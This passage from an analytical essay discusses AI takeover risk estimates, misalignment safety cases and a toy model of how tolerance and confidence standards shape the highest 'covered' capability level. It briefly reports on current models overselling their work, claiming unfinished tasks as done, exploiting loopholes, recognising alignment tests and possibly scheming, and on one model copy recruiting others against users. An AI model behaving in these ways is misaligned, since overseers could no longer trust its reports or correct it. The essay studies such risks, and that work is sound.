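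Christiano, one of the experts Greenblatt had named, gave a much higher figure in November 2026. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says he thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the real risk is much lower, but still considers it exceptionally high with realistic policies. He also says that any such figure is a subjective opinion.

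Much of this disagreement is about future systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% but considers the risk from today's models low, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*. Estimates of the risk from AI in general can therefore rise in the same year as the highest covered capability level, if people expect companies to build much stronger systems soon.

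#### One argument under two standards

In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Samuel Bowman of Anthropic says the argument that models aren't misaligned "almost works" for current ones, because he is fairly convinced that they have no hidden malign intentions. But he doesn't think anyone can rule out rare failures in which something in a conversation makes a model depart from its normal character and the misaligned version gets a chance to do damage. So the argument might pass if a reviewer wants only reasonable confidence, but it would fail a high-assurance standard.

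The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer is more optimistic about much stronger systems. He thinks developers could become more than 90% confident that a superintelligence is safe, and perhaps more than 95% with a couple of years of careful research. They would begin with an AI they have good reason to trust, have it develop and vouch for a slightly stronger one, and repeat the process until they reach superintelligence.

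This may be consistent with Greenblatt's view. With ten such handovers, each 99% reliable, the chance that all succeed is about 90%. To keep the total risk to Greenblatt's limit of 0.25%, each would have to be 99.975% reliable. Someone could accept Clymer's 90% and still agree that no company will write a high-assurance safety case, since the remaining 10% is 40 times that limit.

### Telling progress from a change of standard

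In the toy model, safety research makes real progress when it lowers the risk at every level. If it divides the risk by a factor *F*, the covered level becomes

$$k^* = \log_{10} T + 6 + \log_{10} F - z$$

A looser tolerance, a lower demand for confidence and a real reduction in risk all raise the result in the same way. Here is a hypothetical company over three years:

| Year | Tolerance and confidence | Risk compared with year 1 | Reported level | Level under the year 1 standard |
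|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25%, 95% | the same | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1%, 95% | the same | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1%, 99% | one third | 2.2 | 2.2 |

In year 2, the company appears to make good progress, although nothing is safer. In year 3, its researchers cut the risk by two-thirds, but the reported level drops because the reviewers now require more confidence.

Companies sometimes change their standards openly, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to keep absolute risk acceptable whatever others did. A standard can also loosen without an announcement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that mature industries mostly judge systems against a stable baseline, but a limit on marginal risk shifts with the risk of competitors' models. If those models become twice as risky each year, a company's effective tolerance also doubles, which adds 0.3 to its highest covered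 capability level each year.

Two assessors with different standards can agree on the trend. Suppose both require 95% confidence, but one tolerates a risk of 1% and the other a risk of 1 in 10,000. The first reports a covered level of 2.4 and the second reports 0.4. If research makes systems at every level ten times safer, both reported levels rise by exactly one. People who disagree about acceptable risk could therefore use changes in the covered level to judge whether the field is improving.

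This result depends on the simplest version of the model. If uncertainty grows with capability, a tenfold improvement adds a full level for an assessor who wants 50% confidence but only 0.6 of a level for one who wants 99%. If the improvement is better measurement, the assessor who wants 50% gains nothing. An assessor whose tolerance is below the risk from flawed arguments also gains nothing until someone produces arguments that are less likely to be wrong.

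### Alignment that improves too slowly

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a summary of his intuitions, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares how aligned models are with how aligned they need to be as they become more capable, rather than looking for the highest safe level. He thinks more capable models have also been better aligned by several measures, such as how well they follow their developers' written specifications, but that the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes. Models are still dishonest at times, exploit loopholes in their tasks and give in to attackers.

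When readers asked about the scale of his graphs, Barak said he had left it vague on purpose, but that a logarithmic scale might make sense because each tenfold rise in capability should come with some fixed reduction in the chance of error. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a level 0 model misbehaves seriously in 1 task in 1,000, and people would tolerate 1 in 100. With each level, the actual rate falls threefold, but the tolerable rate falls tenfold because the model does more important work. A level 1 model misbehaves in 1 task in 3,000, which is within the limit of 1 in 1,000. A level 2 model misbehaves in 1 task in 9,000, which slightly exceeds the limit of 1 in 10,000, so level 1 is the highest level covered.

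The models become more reliable at every step, but the covered level is only about 1.9. Someone who looked only at the rate of misbehaviour would see steady improvement and no reason to stop. The example also shows that the choice of tolerance matters more when danger grows more slowly with capability. If people tolerated ten times as much misbehaviour at every level, the covered level would double to 3.8, whereas the same change adds just one level in the first toy model.

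Greenblatt has a less favourable view of current models than Barak. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he wrote that they oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. On the podcast, he said he had expected bad behaviour to become rarer but more extreme, and that this had roughly happened, apart from a recent unexpected increase. If serious incidents become a third as common but ten times as harmful, expected harm more than triples.

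He accepts that better scores on alignment tests are evidence of improvement and would worry more if the scores were getting worse. But he suspects that models recognise most of the tests. Barak also sees this danger. He considers it very good news that models show little sign of scheming, because developers can then use them to monitor each other. If models started scheming, he thinks it would be hard even to measure their alignment. In the toy model, uncertainty would suddenly increase, and the covered level could quickly fall a long way.

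Barak's fourth graph shows how well governments and institutions are preparing for AI, and he considers it the worst news of all. This problem is easy to miss if one looks only at the covered capability level. A model's ability to find software flaws does more damage in a country that takes months to fix its systems than in one that takes days, so the risk at a given level can change even if the model and its safeguards don't.

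### Keeping the measure comparable

The simplest solution is to fix one standard in advance. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a template for showing that a system remains acceptably safe after an update. The developer shows that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety benchmarks, and that its safety indicators in use stay within limits declared beforehand.

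The declared limits matter more, because a comparison with the previous version can miss a slow decline if each change is too small for the test to detect. A limit set before the first update would eventually stop the decline, provided nobody raises it.

A fixed standard can also become useless. With a tolerance of 1 in 100 million, no capability level is covered in the toy model, and this would remain true even if systems became ten times safer. Society may also have good reasons to change how much risk it accepts. In the year the standard changes, the company in the table above could report the result under both the old and the new standard.

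Another option is to publish results for many standards at once, as in the first table of this section. Readers could then pick their own tolerance and confidence, and a change in the official standard wouldn't alter the record. But companies could more easily advertise the most flattering figure. The assessor would also have to estimate how likely the very high risks are, and those estimates usually have the least evidence. The difference between the columns for 95% and 99% may come almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

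The assessor can also leave out the tolerance and report the risk at a fixed capability level. In the toy model, the median risk at level 3 is 1 in 1,000, with a 90% interval from about 1 in 44,000 to 4.4%. If research makes systems at that level three times safer, the median falls to 1 in 3,000, which is progress whatever level of risk is acceptable. This is probably the best way to track the results of safety research, but it is of little use for judging the systems companies are about to release, because these soon pass any fixed level. Greenblatt similarly argues that a fixed set of test tasks becomes too easy, whereas the misbehaviour that worries him most occurs on tasks at the limit of what a model can do.

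A regulator would probably want the risk at one or two fixed capability levels and also at the current frontier. None of these methods prevents assessors from becoming more lenient. To check for that, this year's assessors could re-assess last year's safety case without seeing the old result. If they give it 90% where their predecessors gave it 80%, part of any apparent progress comes from more lenient assessment.

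### Safety cases when companies will go ahead anyway

A covered level is most useful if someone will act on it. Greenblatt expects companies to go ahead without a high-assurance safety case, partly because pausing long enough to produce one could take many years and ruin their competitive position. Like Anthropic, he thinks a relatively responsible company can often reduce total risk more by continuing.

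Greenblatt thinks risk analysis is often the better approach to the technical work if development will continue regardless. An estimate of the risk and of what would reduce it is useful even if the risk is 20%. He worries that researchers spend time on tests that could support a safety case but would change nobody's plans if they revealed a danger. He would prefer tests that help developers choose between safety techniques or could give outsiders clear evidence of a problem. He also thinks writing a safety case encourages researchers to argue that a model is safe instead of finding out whether it is.

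Clymer sees value in working on safety cases even if the argument fails, because doing so improved his own understanding of the risks. It made him think about failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur after release. For example, one copy of a model might turn against its users and then persuade the other copies to do the same. He concluded that developers might need to use a variety of models that are unlikely to fail in the same way, an idea he doesn't think he would have had otherwise. He still prefers risk reports for the near term, because they take less work and companies are more likely to accept them.

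The main reason to keep safety cases is that risk reports have no pass mark. A company can publish an honest risk estimate of 5%, explain how it got the number, and still release the model. A regulator that wants the power to refuse a release will need a pass mark, and it would be hard to choose a good one during an emergency.

Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Christiano as saying that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong and respond appropriately. This immaturity is as much a problem for risk reports as for safety cases. Risk reports and safety cases can share most of their evidence, so a company could publish its current risk estimate and state how much lower it would have to be to meet limits of 5%, 1% and 0.25%.
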